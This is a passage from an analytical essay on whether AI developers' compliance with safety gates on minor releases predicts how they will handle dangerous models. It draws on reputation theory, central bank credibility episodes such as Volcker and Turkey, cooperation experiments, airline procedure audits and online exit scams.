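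A serious objection to treating minor releases as evidence is that an opportunistic developer knows outsiders are counting its clean releases. If it loses 2 by following each gate, the trust it earns may make up for that at once by bringing customers or lighter regulation. If the record also persuades a government to leave the decision about a dangerous model to the developer, the opportunist can skip the gate for that model and gain 150. The more weight outsiders put on minor releases, the more reason it has to handle them perfectly. A developer that planned to break its promise would want the same record as a committed developer, and it would be most careful just before the dangerous release.

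Axelrod's *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979) applies similar reasoning to governments that have a double agent or have cracked an opponent's code. Using such a resource usually risks exposing it, so a rational government saves it until the stakes exceed some threshold. Until then, the opponent sees nothing unusual in a series of unimportant events. Axelrod warns that leaders may be overconfident that they can predict their opponents just when the stakes become large.

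Axelrod's rule sometimes favors acting before the largest prize appears. In a dice game, for example, waiting for a better roll costs money. A player who accepts any roll wins $7 on average, one who waits for a three or more wins $8.25, and one who holds out for a six loses $3. An opportunistic developer might therefore break its promise over a fairly dangerous and profitable model because a better opportunity may never come. The broken promise would give outsiders some warning before an even more dangerous model.

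Trusting a developer can give it an opportunity to break the rules. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) model a spy who at first avoids using stolen information to appear ignorant. The target becomes less guarded, which makes the information more tempting to use. Eventually the spy uses it and is exposed. Similarly, a regulator that stops inspecting a developer after several years without a violation gives the developer more to gain from a breach.

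An opportunistic developer's good behaviour still has some value. Morris distinguishes a discipline effect, in which concern for reputation makes a bad adviser behave better now, from a sorting effect, in which the listener learns what kind of adviser they have. An opportunist that passes the safety checks for every minor release has properly tested those models, so outsiders benefit from the discipline effect, but they learn nothing about what it will do with a dangerous model.

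A strong concern for reputation can also distort how a committed developer behaves. In Morris's model, a good adviser may lie to avoid looking biased, and if they care enough about their reputation, their advice conveys no information. A committed developer under close scrutiny might similarly delay a harmless model or exaggerate its dangers to look careful. Outsiders would then learn less from the developer's delays and warnings.

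### Costs that an opportunist won't copy

One reply to Sobel is that a committed developer can do something that an opportunist would lose too much by imitating. Vickers (1986) modelled monetary policy this way, with a committed policymaker who accepts losses that an opportunist won't.

*Inflation and Reputation* (Backus and Driffill, 1985) helps explain where such losses come from. It uses Kreps and Wilson's analysis to model a government's credibility, and shows why trying to reduce inflation may cause a recession. Take Barro and Gordon's central bank again, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 10. Suppose the public thinks that the bank is committed to zero inflation with probability 0.30 and that an opportunist would choose 10. The public then expects inflation of 7. A bank that delivers zero loses 70, because inflation is so far below what people expected, whereas it would have lost only 20 by choosing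 10. The committed bank therefore loses 50 more by keeping its promise, and an opportunist might not think a better reputation worth that much.

A safety signal from an AI developer is informative only if an opportunist would lose more by copying it than it would gain. Suppose an opportunist expects to gain 150 from a dangerous release ten periods from now, but only if outsiders trust it by then. At a discount factor of 0.9, that gain is worth about 52 today. The opportunist will therefore copy a delay that loses it 30 but not one that loses it 60, unless it also expects to benefit from trust in the meantime. As the dangerous release comes closer, the present value of the gain rises toward 150, and a delay that loses it 60 no longer distinguishes an opportunist from a sincere developer.

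The signal must also be worthwhile for the committed developer. It can be, because a committed developer treats harm to the public as its own loss, and so gives up less by delaying an unsafe product than an opportunist that cares only about revenue. But a committed developer that is short of money may be unable to afford a delay that a rich opportunist can, so an expensive signal may show wealth as much as commitment.

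Passing many gates that each require a small sacrifice is a weaker signal than making one large sacrifice, even if the total is the same. A developer that gives up 2 units at each of a hundred gates gives up 200 altogether, but it does so gradually and can collect the benefits of trust after each gate. An opportunist can stop whenever the next sacrifice isn't worth making. When it faces a single sacrifice of 200, it has to decide whether its reputation is worth that much to it.

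Another difficulty is the assumption that some developers keep their rule however much they lose by it. *Trust and Betrayals* (2020) develops reputation models without such a type, so every type is tempted. Developers may be like this, each with a limit on the loss it would accept to keep a gate. Suppose outsiders think a developer's limit is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 200. Before seeing any record, they put the chance that it would accept a loss of 150 at 25%. If they learn that it kept a gate at a loss of 2, the chance rises to 25.3%. A hundred more gates kept at a loss of 2 wouldn't raise it further, because they only confirm that the limit is above 2. If the developer had instead kept one gate at a loss of 100, the chance would be 50%.

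### Raising the stakes gradually

Outsiders may also be able to expose an opportunist before much is at stake. *Starting Small and Commitment* (Watson, 2002) studies partners who jointly set the stakes at each point without knowing whether the other will cooperate or betray them. They generally start small and let the stakes grow. Each partner soon learns which type the other is, and good partners can cooperate however pessimistic they were about each other at first.

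A record of minor releases exposes an opportunistic developer only if that developer prefers a small betrayal now to a larger one later, which depends on how quickly the stakes rise. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) analyses a related case, in which an adviser doesn't know whether a decision-maker is biased. A biased decision-maker who follows the bias reveals it and gets no useful advice afterwards. In the two-period version, the biased decision-maker is indifferent between behaving well at first and following the bias immediately when the second decision matters 4*b*² times as much as the first, where *b* is the size of the bias. If *b* is 1, this threshold is four, so the biased decision-maker waits if the second decision matters ten times as much as the first, but follows the bias immediately if it matters only twice as much.

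The adviser in Atakan and colleagues' model prefers stakes that grow at exactly the rate that leaves a biased person indifferent. With *b* at 1 and three decisions, the decisions carry 1/21, 4/21 and 16/21 of the total stakes. The adviser benefits from communicating even with a biased person, so the adviser doesn't want to expose the bias at the start. Outsiders who fear a catastrophic release have more reason to want an opportunist exposed early, so they should want the stakes to rise more slowly. Andreoni and coauthors, who ran experiments on cooperation, similarly recommend later stakes that are larger than the first, "but not too much larger".

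For minor releases to expose an opportunistic AI developer, the gain from betraying outsiders would have to grow in small steps from one release to the next. Suppose an opportunist has a discount factor of 0.9, can betray outsiders only once, and cares only about the gain from doing so. It will wait whenever the next release offers a gain more than about 11% larger than the current one. Going from a gain of 2 to a gain of 150 in steps of 11% would take 41 releases. If a developer goes straight from routine updates to a dangerous model, an opportunist has no reason to reveal itself during the minor releases.

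Watson's partners also control the stakes, whereas outsiders have little influence over how fast models become more capable. Outsiders do control some of what follows, since a customer can begin with a small contract and a government can allow access to a model in stages. Axelrod points out that treaties can sometimes divide a withdrawal or an arms reduction into steps with roughly equal stakes, so that neither side ever has much to gain from surprising the other. But releasing a model in stages won't help if it is dangerous inside the company before the first customer uses it.

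### Which minor gates are informative

Outsiders can learn about a developer from whether it followed safety procedures in a minor release if an opportunist would be much more likely to skip them than a committed developer would. They learn more if following the procedures required a real sacrifice at the time. Outsiders should therefore look at the minor releases that the developer had most reason to rush, such as those just before a rival's launch. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022) find the same pattern in *A reputation for honesty*, which models players who announce what they intend to do. When players keep their word in situations where a breach was likely, others become more confident that they are honest.

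Passing a gate also reveals more if the developer could have skipped it unnoticed, because an opportunist has much less reason to comply when it expects nobody to find out. But outsiders must learn afterwards what the developer did, perhaps from an auditor or a former employee, or they will count skipped gates as passes. If 80% of breaches at the costly gates in the table are never discovered, five apparent passes raise the probability from 0.30 to only 0.42, instead of 0.93. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023) shows that when an opportunistic firm can erase its bad records, customers may remain unconvinced even after a long run of good ones, because only the length of the record can signal honesty.

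A record of minor releases is more informative if the safety procedure has sometimes stopped or delayed one. If thirty models passed a test on schedule, they may all have been safe, or the developer may have designed the test so that nothing would fail. An outsider who sees only the results can't tell which. A developer that held back a minor feature because of a bad result has shown that it will act on unwelcome evidence, as its promise about dangerous models requires. But the delay must also have been against its commercial interests. A developer that would have postponed the feature anyway to fix a fault has shown much less.

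OpenAI's two-week halt to reinforcement learning in August 2026 is an example of mixed evidence. OpenAI stopped work it wanted to do, but it also had defences to repair and knew that outsiders were paying attention, so an opportunistic developer might have stopped as well.

### When the developer changes

A developer's record shows how it behaved in the past, but the company can change. New leaders may not share their predecessors' commitment, and new investors may want returns sooner. *Rational Expectations and Policy Credibility Following a Change in Regime* (Backus and Driffill, 1985) examines an economy in which people know neither what a new government will do nor how the public will react. The old regime's record can't settle the question, so the government and the public have to learn from each other's actions until the uncertainty is resolved.

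Suppose that between one release and the next there is a 10% chance of a change after which the probability that the developer is committed is again 0.30. If passes at costly gates had raised that probability to 0.93, it would fall to 0.71 after four intervals without new evidence and to 0.57 after eight. However many cheap passes the developer accumulates, the probability settles no higher than about 0.51, compared with about 0.92 after each pass at costly gates.

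Decay also means that a developer has to keep giving outsiders evidence, because they assume that its type may have changed. It also gives a disgraced developer a chance to recover its reputation. In Kreps and Wilson's model, one surrender permanently proves that the chain is weak, but if types can change, outsiders who were certain that a developer was opportunistic will gradually become less certain. In this example, even without new evidence, they would put the probability that it is committed at about 0.20 after ten intervals. A new chief executive might persuade them to reconsider sooner, though they would still need to see whether the developer's conduct changed.

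A change in competitive position can alter a developer's temptation to skip safety procedures even if its type stays the same. An opportunist that passed 90% of its gates while leading the industry might pass only 50% after a rival overtakes it. Its earlier passes remain weak evidence of how it will behave under this pressure, but each new pass is much stronger evidence. With the numbers in the table, three passes after the developer falls behind would give outsiders about as much evidence as 24 passes while it was ahead.

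## How central banks gained credibility and how far the comparison holds

Much of the theory of reputation grew out of arguments about central banks, which have since kept and broken enough promises to test it. Central banks also seem well placed to earn trust through routine conduct, because they decide on interest rates several times a year and everyone can see what happens to prices afterwards.

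### What central bankers think builds credibility

In *Central-Bank Credibility: Why Do We Care? How Do We Build It?* (2000), Alan Blinder, a Princeton economist and former vice chair of the US Federal Reserve, reported answers from 84 heads of central banks and, for comparison, a group of academic economists. They used a five-point scale to rate how much credibility matters, the reasons it matters and the ways a central bank can build it. Among the ways to build it, the central bankers rated a history of living up to one's word highest, with independence from the government just behind. A history of fighting inflation came next, along with transparency. They gave the lowest rating to contracts that would penalise central bankers personally for high inflation, an idea that many theorists liked.

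*Credibility and Transparency of Central Banks* (2004) put Blinder's questions to private-sector economists, who have to decide whether to believe central bankers. Like the central bankers, they ranked a history of honesty and independence as the best ways to earn credibility, which is some evidence that the central bankers weren't just flattering themselves. Policymakers still care about being believed. In a survey of euro-area policymakers that Ehrmann (2024) describes, more than 70% called credibility and trust an extremely important aim of their communication.

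These surveys support the idea that a record matters, but don't show which part of it matters. A history of honesty could consist of a hundred routine announcements or one promise kept through a painful recession. The respondents were also giving opinions about what persuades people, which is weaker evidence than seeing people change their minds.

### The Volcker disinflation

The best-documented case of a central bank regaining lost credibility began in August 1979, when Paul Volcker became chairman of the Fed. Inflation was 9% and rising. *The Incredible Volcker Disinflation* (Goodfriend and King, 2005) uses economic data and transcripts of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, to reconstruct what followed.

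The committee's main instrument is the federal funds rate, the rate at which banks lend to each other overnight. To judge whether people believed its promise of low inflation, members watched the interest rate on ten-year government bonds. Lenders demand a higher rate when they expect high inflation over the next decade, so the bond rate should have fallen if they believed the promise.

Volcker inherited a Fed with a poor record of fighting inflation. It had raised rates sharply in 1968–69, 1973–74 and 1978, but each time inflation was no lower two or three years later. In October 1979 he announced a new procedure that gave priority to controlling the money supply. When he travelled around the country the next month, the first question people asked him was "are you going to stick with it?"

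At first the Fed retreated. It raised the funds rate to 19% by early April 1980, but a recession had begun, and President Carter's new controls on consumer credit made it worse. The Fed cut the rate to 9% by July, and in the autumn inflation was still above 10%. Goodfriend and King think this retreat probably damaged the Fed's credibility and made the eventual disinflation harder on the economy, because the public had again seen the Fed cut rates in a recession before inflation was under control.

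The second attempt began late in 1980. The funds rate was back at nearly 19% by December and, apart from a dip in the spring, stayed around there until July 1981, when a new recession started. The committee kept policy tight anyway.

| | Inflation | Federal funds rate | Ten-year bond rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1980 | 11% | 16%, then 19% | over 12.5% |
| Early 1981 | over 10% | 19% | about 13% |
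| Mid-1982 | under 6% | over 14% | over 14% |
| First half of 1983 | about 4% | 8–9% | 10% or more |

Between early 1981 and mid-1982, inflation fell by more than four points while the ten-year rate rose. The ten-year rate peaked above 15% in October 1981, after the Fed had held its own rate near 19% for most of a year. Lenders could see inflation falling but apparently did not expect it to stay down. Even in 1983, with inflation at 4%, they wanted at least 10%. Goodfriend and King consider the Fed's credibility secure only after it had contained another surge in long-term rates in 1983–84 and the ten-year rate had fallen to 7.5% in 1986. Long-term rates jumped again in 1987.

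As the Fed brought inflation down, unemployment rose from about 6% when Volcker took office to 10.8% at the end of 1982. By a conventional calculation, the country lost a total of about 20% of one year's output. That was less than economists had feared. A 1978 survey of economic models had put the loss at 6% to 18% of a year's output for each point cut from inflation, or 36% to 108% for a six-point reduction.

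Many economists conclude that Volcker's credibility made the disinflation cheaper than expected. Goodfriend and King draw nearly the opposite conclusion, that it was expensive because people didn't believe him. In their model, firms set prices according to the inflation they expect next and the strength of demand now:

inflation = expected inflation + h × (output − capacity)

Suppose the Fed has brought inflation down from 10% to 6% and wants to hold it there, but people think it equally likely that the Fed will give up and inflation will return to 10%, so they expect 8%. The Fed can then keep inflation at 6% only by holding output far enough below capacity to offset the extra two points. If people thought the chance of the Fed giving up was only 10%, they would expect 6.4%, and keeping inflation at 6% would require one fifth as much lost output.

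The model produces a slump roughly like the real one when inflation falls by six points over ten quarters and belief in the policy stays at zero for a year, then rises steadily over the next three. This shows that disbelief could have caused the whole loss, but not that it did, because the model leaves out every other cause by design and the path of belief was chosen to fit the story. Long-term rates also depend on more than expected inflation, and part of the ten-year rate in 1982 reflected how expensive all borrowing had become. The transcripts are better evidence because they show that committee members read the bond market the same way at the time and kept policy tight partly for that reason.

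### Easy decisions or costly ones

The Fed also made minor promises, which resemble an AI developer's minor release gates. Since 1975 it had announced targets for the growth of the money supply, which anyone could compare with published figures. It overshot them in 1976, 1977 and 1978. In October 1979 it raised its target for the narrowest measure of money from 1.5–4.5% to 3–6%, and met it. Committee members took the targets seriously after that. Frank Morris of the Boston Fed warned that the financial community was "watching us like hawks". To avoid missing the targets, the committee sometimes let interest rates move in ways it disliked.

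This probably didn't persuade many people. Goodfriend and King find that money growth was no steadier after 1979 than before, so an outsider who followed the figures would not have noticed that the Fed had changed. Interest rates did change, but the change was hard to interpret because rates also rise when a central bank merely accommodates high inflation. In 1981–82, unlike in every earlier attempt, the Fed did not retreat when the recession came.

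The Fed therefore seems to have gained its credibility from several painful decisions over about five years rather than from one dramatic act. In 1981 the committee could have eased policy at any meeting, but it knew what people would conclude. One governor, Frederick Schultz, said easing would make everybody think it had "let the inflationary cat out of the bag".

Bayes' rule predicts this slowness when initial confidence is low. The five costly gates that raised outsiders' confidence in a developer from 0.30 to 0.93 would have raised it only to 0.60 if it had started at 0.05 because the developer had repeatedly backed down. A developer with a record of broken promises should expect outsiders to be just as slow to trust it, and a few months of orderly paperwork would do little to change that.

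A more sceptical reading is that credibility had little to do with the fall in inflation in the 1980s. After inflation fell again in 2022–24, the economist Şebnem Kalemli-Özcan argued that the Fed's credibility had done more than its rate increases, because everyone knew it would not tolerate a spiral of wages and prices. *Central bank credibility* (2026), from the central banking think tank OMFIF, questions whether "everyone" includes households. In surveys, households' expectations follow what they pay for things such as petrol, and few people seem to think about the central bank when they ask for a raise. If that is right, most Americans in the 1980s came to expect low inflation because they had lived with it for some years, without forming any view of the Fed's character. Bond traders, by contrast, plainly did think about the Fed. This difference matters for AI because the public has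 no equivalent of petrol prices from which to learn whether a developer will keep its promise about dangerous models.

### Credibility did not make disinflation cheap

If people believe a central bank because of its record or its independence, it should be able to bring inflation down with less lost output. Economists measure this loss with the sacrifice ratio, the output lost for each percentage point that inflation falls. Adam Posen tested the idea in *Central Bank Independence and Disinflationary Credibility* (1998) by comparing disinflations in 17 OECD countries. He found no sign that countries with independent central banks had lower sacrifice ratios.

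Germany's Bundesbank had perhaps the best reputation of any central bank, yet Debelle and Fischer point out that the country went through two big recessions, in the early 1980s and in 1993–94, to keep inflation low. They call this puzzling, given the bank's supposedly massive credibility.

Researchers dispute this result. *Central Bank Independence, Speed of Disinflation and the Sacrifice Ratio* (Diana and Sidiropoulos, 2004) found lower sacrifice ratios where central banks were more independent, using data from 18 OECD countries between 1960 and 1990. With so few countries, the findings can easily depend on which disinflations researchers count and how they measure lost output. Even promises that people believe may not save much output, because many firms and unions have already signed contracts based on the old rate of inflation, and an announcement doesn't change those contracts.

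Posen's finding weakens the assumption that an institution with the right structure will be believed when it matters, and the same doubt applies to an AI developer with a safety committee and a published framework. The finding doesn't show that reputations are useless, since Posen compared legal arrangements and not records of kept promises. But the Bundesbank's experience suggests that a trusted institution may suffer nearly as much harm each time it keeps a difficult promise as it would without that trust, so a developer can't count on its reputation to make the next delay painless.

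### How Turkey's central bank lost its credibility

Turkey shows how quickly a central bank can lose credibility. President Erdoğan believes that high interest rates cause inflation, the reverse of what most economists think. In July 2019 he dismissed the central bank's governor, Murat Çetinkaya. He explained that the government had told Çetinkaya several times to cut rates and "he didn't do what was necessary" (Carnegie Endowment, 2019).

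Naci Ağbal took over in late 2020, after a second dismissal. He raised the bank's interest rate by 8.75 percentage points in four months, to 19%. According to the Yetkin Report (2021), a Turkish news site, long-term bond yields stayed mostly flat after his last increase, a sign that investors had begun to believe him. Two days after that increase, Erdoğan dismissed him too. BusinessLIVE's *Central Bank of Erdogan makes Turkey a tougher sell to foreign investors* (2021) reported that the lira fell by as much as 15% the next Monday and the ten-year bond yield rose by the most on record. An economist quoted by the Associated Press (2021) wrote that Erdoğan had removed the bank's leadership "once too often, leaving the bank with no credibility".

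*Exchange Rate and Inflation Under Weak Monetary Policy* (Gürkaynak, Kısacıkoğlu and Lee, 2022) describes what happened next. The new governor, the fourth in three years, was a former member of parliament for the governing party who had written newspaper columns in favour of Erdoğan's theory. In August 2021 the bank resisted a public demand for a cut and promised to keep its rate above inflation until there were strong signs of a lasting fall in inflation. The lira gained about 4% over the next few weeks. In September, with inflation at 19.25%, the bank cut its rate to 18%. By December it had cut the rate by a total of five points, and the price of a dollar in lira had more than doubled.

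Long-term interest rates in Turkey rose while the central bank was cutting its own, because lenders had concluded that it was no longer trying to control inflation. Official inflation reached 36% at the end of 2021 and 80% by the following August. Gürkaynak and colleagues rule out government debt as the original cause, since it was low and stable. That makes this a fairly clean case of a change in policy. However, investors in March 2021 feared both lower interest rates and a loss of credibility, and the fall in the lira doesn't show how much each fear contributed.

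Ağbal's interest rate increases were the kind of sacrifice that should build trust, and to some extent they did. But investors had learned only about Ağbal, and he could be removed overnight. Similarly, an AI developer's good record under one safety team is weak evidence if the chief executive can overrule or replace that team when a dangerous and valuable model is ready. Minor releases rarely reveal whether that would happen, because the chief executive has no reason to intervene in them.

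### Political pressure on the Federal Reserve

The United States has recently faced a milder version of the same test. President Trump demanded lower rates throughout 2025. *The Federal Reserve's Independence Is Under Attack* (Frantz, 2026) describes how Trump also threatened to force out the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, and launched a criminal investigation of him, while Powell insisted he would ignore political pressure.

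The most systematic evidence comes from *Quantifying Political Pressure on Central Banks* (Baretti, Collodel and Zacché, 2026), which used language models to search nearly 12,000 Reuters articles from 1988 to 2025 for times when politicians publicly pressed the Fed, then measured how markets moved that day. Each call for lower rates reduced the interest rate that traders expected for the current month by about 0.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), equivalent to raising the chance of a quarter-point cut by nearly four percentage points. Only presidents' remarks had an effect, and it vanished beyond three months.

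Expected inflation didn't detectably change. The researchers measured it with inflation swaps, contracts whose prices reflect the inflation traders expect over the next two or ten years. They conclude that traders thought the Fed might give in a little in the short run but would still meet its inflation target.

That conclusion is reasonable for a single remark but less secure for a long campaign. The published margins of error imply that a remark raised ten-year expectations by no more than about a quarter of a basis point on average, so a hundred remarks could still have added a quarter of a percentage point without being detected. The study also averages over four decades. Baretti and colleagues mention preliminary work by Frankovic and Karau on Trump's second term, which found that his interventions also raised gold prices and market volatility and lowered share prices and the dollar,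 a sign that investors saw more risk in American assets.

Pressure looks more harmful in studies that cover cases where it worked. Thomas Drechsel, an economist at the University of Maryland, reconstructed nearly a century of contacts between presidents and Fed chairs. According to Verdickt's summary, Drechsel found that pressure caused a lasting rise in prices and strongly affected inflation expectations, with almost no benefit to the economy. His main example is Richard Nixon, who pushed the Fed to cut rates before the 1972 election.

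Taken with Turkey, this suggests that investors distinguish between an institution under pressure and one that has yielded. In July 2026 Powell's successor, Kevin Warsh, promised that the Fed would stay independent and bring inflation down. According to ABC News' *Federal Reserve Chair Warsh emphasizes political independence, signals focus on inflation* (2026), this probably ruled out the cuts Trump wanted. A month later Bini Smaghi (2026), in *Kevin Warsh’s Midterm Dilemma*, wrote that Warsh wanted to raise rates but not before the November elections. It was easier for Warsh to promise independence than to raise rates before an election. An AI developer under pressure from investors is in much the same position. Outsiders needn't think worse of it for being tempted, but they learn little from its assurances until it has refused something its investors want.

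### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Central banks and AI developers both announce rules in advance, act on them frequently in public, and face the most pressure to abandon them when keeping them matters most. These similarities support treating a developer's past conduct as some evidence of whether it will keep its promises, but most of the differences make it harder to infer from minor releases how the developer will handle dangerous ones.

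The public could judge Volcker without understanding his procedures, because statisticians published inflation figures every month and anyone could see whether inflation was falling. Outsiders can't judge an AI developer this way. When a developer holds back a dangerous model, nothing happens, and nobody can show afterwards what the model would have done. Results from minor releases are also weak evidence. If skipping safety procedures caused visible harm in only one release in a hundred, a developer could skip them fifty times and still have a 61% chance of causing no visible harm. Because outsiders can't check a developer's account of its conduct against results, they have to inspect the conduct itself, which considerably weakens the inference from central banks to AI developers.

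The Fed could see from the bond market every day how much lenders doubted it. Lenders had good reason to judge carefully whether the Fed would give in, because their own money was at stake, and a retreat would have raised the government's borrowing costs at once. No comparable market shows how much people trust an AI developer's promise. The developer's share price wouldn't show this, since investors might welcome the early release of a dangerous but profitable model. Each release in which the developer follows its safety procedures is still just as informative without such a market, but the developer is under less pressure to keep its promise, because it may not notice that it is losing trust and may not suffer for it quickly.

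In Goodfriend and King's account, doubts about Volcker's promise increased the economic damage from keeping it, which gave the Fed a strong reason of its own to become credible. A developer that delays a release loses about as much whether or not its customers believed it would wait. Its losses grow only if rivals doubt the promise and keep racing. The developer therefore has less to gain from a reputation for firmness, and outsiders have less reason to assume that it is building one.

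Legislatures require central banks by law to keep prices stable, and the officials who set interest rates earn nothing from surprise inflation. AI developers have no such mandate, and their leaders decide on releases from which their companies will profit. A developer that follows a safety rule voluntarily therefore reveals more about its intentions than an official who carries out the law. But when a dangerous model arrives, outsiders have little except the developer's record to rely on. In Turkey, even a central bank with a formal inflation target gave in to political pressure once its governors could be dismissed at will. Overall, the lack of a mandate weakens a developer's promise about dangerous releases more than it strengthens the evidence from its record.

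High interest rates hurt borrowers and put people out of work, but the Federal Reserve had no competitor that could take its business if it kept rates high. An AI developer that delays a powerful model may lose customers and staff to a company that doesn't. This pressure is usually weak for a minor update and strong for a leading model, so a developer can follow its safety procedures on every minor release without facing the pressure most likely to make it break its promise. Compliance on minor releases is therefore weaker evidence that it will keep its promises about dangerous ones, unless it had good reason to rush those minor releases.

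When the Fed raised its rate to 19%, the same committee used the same instrument as for a quarter-point change, so a small increase was a small version of the large one. A minor AI release rarely requires anything like OpenAI's halt to training in August 2026, so a developer can handle hundreds of them without once doing the hardest part of holding back a dangerous model. This makes its record on minor releases weaker evidence that it would keep its promises about dangerous ones. The Fed's history is a further reason for caution, because it had adjusted rates for decades and people still didn't believe it would keep them high through a recession until it had done so.

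The Fed failed to control inflation in 1980 but could try again within months, and succeeded, because a country can recover from the damage inflation does. People could therefore judge the Fed by several tests of the promise they cared about. A developer that fails its first serious test may release something it can't recall, so outsiders need to know beforehand whether it will keep its promise. But if dangerous capabilities arrive gradually, a developer may face a series of costly delays before the one that matters most. Those delays would be much closer to what Volcker did in 1981 than following safety procedures for any number of minor updates.

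## Whether conduct at low stakes predicts conduct at high stakes in other fields

Experimenters can use volunteers and small sums of money to test whether people behave differently when the stakes change, whereas nobody could rerun Volcker's disinflation with lower stakes to see whether the Fed would have acted differently. Records from airlines, online markets and refineries also show what people did at both low and high stakes.

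### Experiments in which the stakes grow

Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) had 110 students at the University of Wisconsin play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by being selfish, but both do better if both cooperate. A player could either keep a sum of money or give the partner three times as much. Each pair played twice and then split up, for a total of 1,100 pairings. The sums for the two plays always added up to ten points, which a computer divided between the plays at random.

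| Share of the stakes held back for the second play | Cooperated in the first play | Cooperated in the second play |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 38% |
| 50% | 42% | 14% |
| 70% | 67% | 13% |
| 90% | 78% | 8% |

The less money was at stake in the first play, the more people cooperated in it, and the fewer cooperated later when more was at stake. Selfish players had good reason to be generous when it cost them little, because it might persuade their partner to be generous later.

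Andreoni and Samuelson's counts also allow a direct test of whether early conduct predicts later conduct. In the 894 pairings where both plays were worth something, players who had cooperated in the first play cooperated in the second 23% of the time, compared with 17% for players who had been selfish at first. Early cooperators were thus about a third more likely to cooperate later, but most of them still did not. The comparison somewhat understates the link, because it pools all the ways of dividing the stakes between the two plays, and the divisions that encouraged cooperation in the first play discouraged it in the second.

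Pairs still earned most by starting small, with about two-thirds of the stakes in the second game. A follow-up, *Building Rational Cooperation On Their Own* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2018), let players propose how to divide the stakes, and the computer chose one of each pair's two proposals. On average, 36% of players proposed to start small in the first six rounds, and 54% did in the last six. In the second half of the experiment, these pairs also earned about 10% more than pairs whose stakes the computer had set. The researchers suspect that players learned something about a partner's character from the stakes the partner was willing to accept.

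How fast the stakes rise also matters, as an experiment at Renmin University in Beijing showed in 2010. The 256 participants, mostly students, worked in groups of four. In each period, each member either paid a fixed stake into a common pool or paid nothing. If all four paid, each got back double their stake. If anyone didn't pay, those who had paid lost their money. Some groups played for a high stake, usually 14 points, from the start. Others played for 2 points for six periods and then jumped to the high stake, while a third set of groups reached it in steps of 2 points.

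By the last period, 61% of the groups whose stakes rose gradually were succeeding, compared with 33% of those whose stakes jumped and 17% of those that started at high stakes. Before the stakes became high, about 70% of both the gradual groups and the jump groups were succeeding. More than 90% of the successful gradual groups kept succeeding after each increase, but fewer than half of the successful jump groups did so after the jump. Success at low stakes therefore predicted success at slightly higher stakes well, but did so poorly when the stakes were seven times as high.

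With only 18 groups in each of these arms, the advantage of raising the stakes gradually rather than all at once falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The game also leaves out temptation, since nobody gains by refusing to pay when the other three pay. It tests whether people trust each other enough to act together, whereas a developer with a valuable and dangerous model could be tempted to break its promise.

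The experimenters then mixed everyone into new groups. People from the gradual groups contributed more often than the others at first (86% of the time, compared with 74%), but the difference was gone by the second period, so their good conduct had depended largely on whom they were dealing with.

### Crews that skip procedures

Airlines have collected much more evidence than any laboratory. In a Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), a trained observer sits in the cockpit during an ordinary flight and records what the crew does. Crews volunteer, and nobody punishes them for what the observer sees. *Intentionally Noncompliant* (Werfelman, 2013) describes results from more than 20,000 of these flights at over 70 airlines. James Klinect, who runs the organisation that collected the results, had presented them to a safety conference.

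On 49% of the flights, the crew deliberately departed from procedure at least once, for instance by running through a checklist from memory. Crews that never did so averaged 2.1 unintentional errors per flight, compared with 3.9 for crews that did so once and 7.5 for crews that did so at least twice. All three groups faced about the same number of difficulties, such as storms and awkward instructions from air traffic control, so harder flights don't seem to explain the gap.

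These figures are weaker evidence of prediction than they look. The observers counted both kinds of error on the same flight, and the averages don't show which came first. Observers also can't know what a pilot intended. If a crew misses the same altitude call four or five times in one phase of a flight, observers record one deliberate breach, so a crew that is merely careless will have high counts of both kinds of error. Nearly all the errors were also recoverable. The audits show that small breaches and small mistakes tend to occur together, but they don't show that small breaches lead to disasters.

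Cord and Powell (2024), in *What Intentional Non-Compliance Tells Us About System Safety*, found that crews deliberately broke procedure on 40% of 700 audited flights by the US Air Force's transport command. On 10% of the flights, a crew failed to catch or correct such a breach, but this rarely left the aircraft in an unsafe state. Cord and Powell treat a breach as a sign that the procedure, rather than the crew, may be at fault, and the command has since simplified some of its checklists. If Cord and Powell are right, outsiders who punish every breach equally will learn less than they could.

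One crash connects small breaches to a disaster much more closely. In May 2014 a Gulfstream business jet ran off the end of a runway at Bedford, Massachusetts, killing all seven people on board. The pilots had not released the gust lock, which holds the control surfaces still while an aircraft is parked. Before takeoff they should have moved the controls through their full range, which would have revealed the problem at once. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff Gulfstream Aerospace Corporation G-IV, N121JM* reports that these pilots had failed to complete that check before 98% of their previous 175 takeoffs.

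Anyone who had seen that record could have predicted, almost with certainty, that the pilots would skip the check on the day they needed it. The same two people faced the same check and saved the same few moments by skipping it, and they had no reason to behave differently because they didn't know this takeoff was the dangerous one. Nobody could have predicted the crash itself from the record, since skipping the check does no harm unless something is wrong with the controls.

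The shortcut was also common among other crews. The NTSB asked the National Business Aviation Association, a trade group, to find out how often crews skipped the check. The association's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) covers 143,756 flights between 2013 and 2015. Crews did only part of the check before 15.6% of these flights and none of it before another 2%. The Bedford pilots were therefore far worse than average, and a record as bad as theirs was much stronger evidence about them than an occasional lapse would have been.

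### Honest about cheap goods

Online markets offer many examples of people who behave well at low stakes in order to cheat at high ones. For years, a positive rating on the auction site eBay counted the same whether the item was a laptop or a recipe. In 2006 the economists Jennifer Brown and John Morgan described sellers who listed nearly worthless items for about a cent, which people bought for the positive rating that came with the sale. Someone who bought enough of these could look like an experienced and trustworthy trader within days.

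A seller can also earn good ratings honestly and then use them to cheat. A seller who honestly sells 200 phone cases at $3 each takes in only $600, and might make more than that by taking payment for one laptop and never sending it. The enemy in Sobel's model behaves this way. Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu followed eBay sellers over time and found that sellers received more negative ratings than usual just before they left the site. Some of these sellers were probably using their good ratings to cheat, though others may have been failing businesses that could no longer deliver.

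In an exit scam, a trader builds up trust, collects as much money as possible and disappears. Evolution, an illegal market on the dark web, held buyers' payments until their goods arrived. Its administrators passed on the money reliably for about a year, then closed the site in March 2015 and disappeared with bitcoin worth an estimated $12 million. Each completed sale had made the market look safer and drawn in more money, so the good record increased the temptation to steal.

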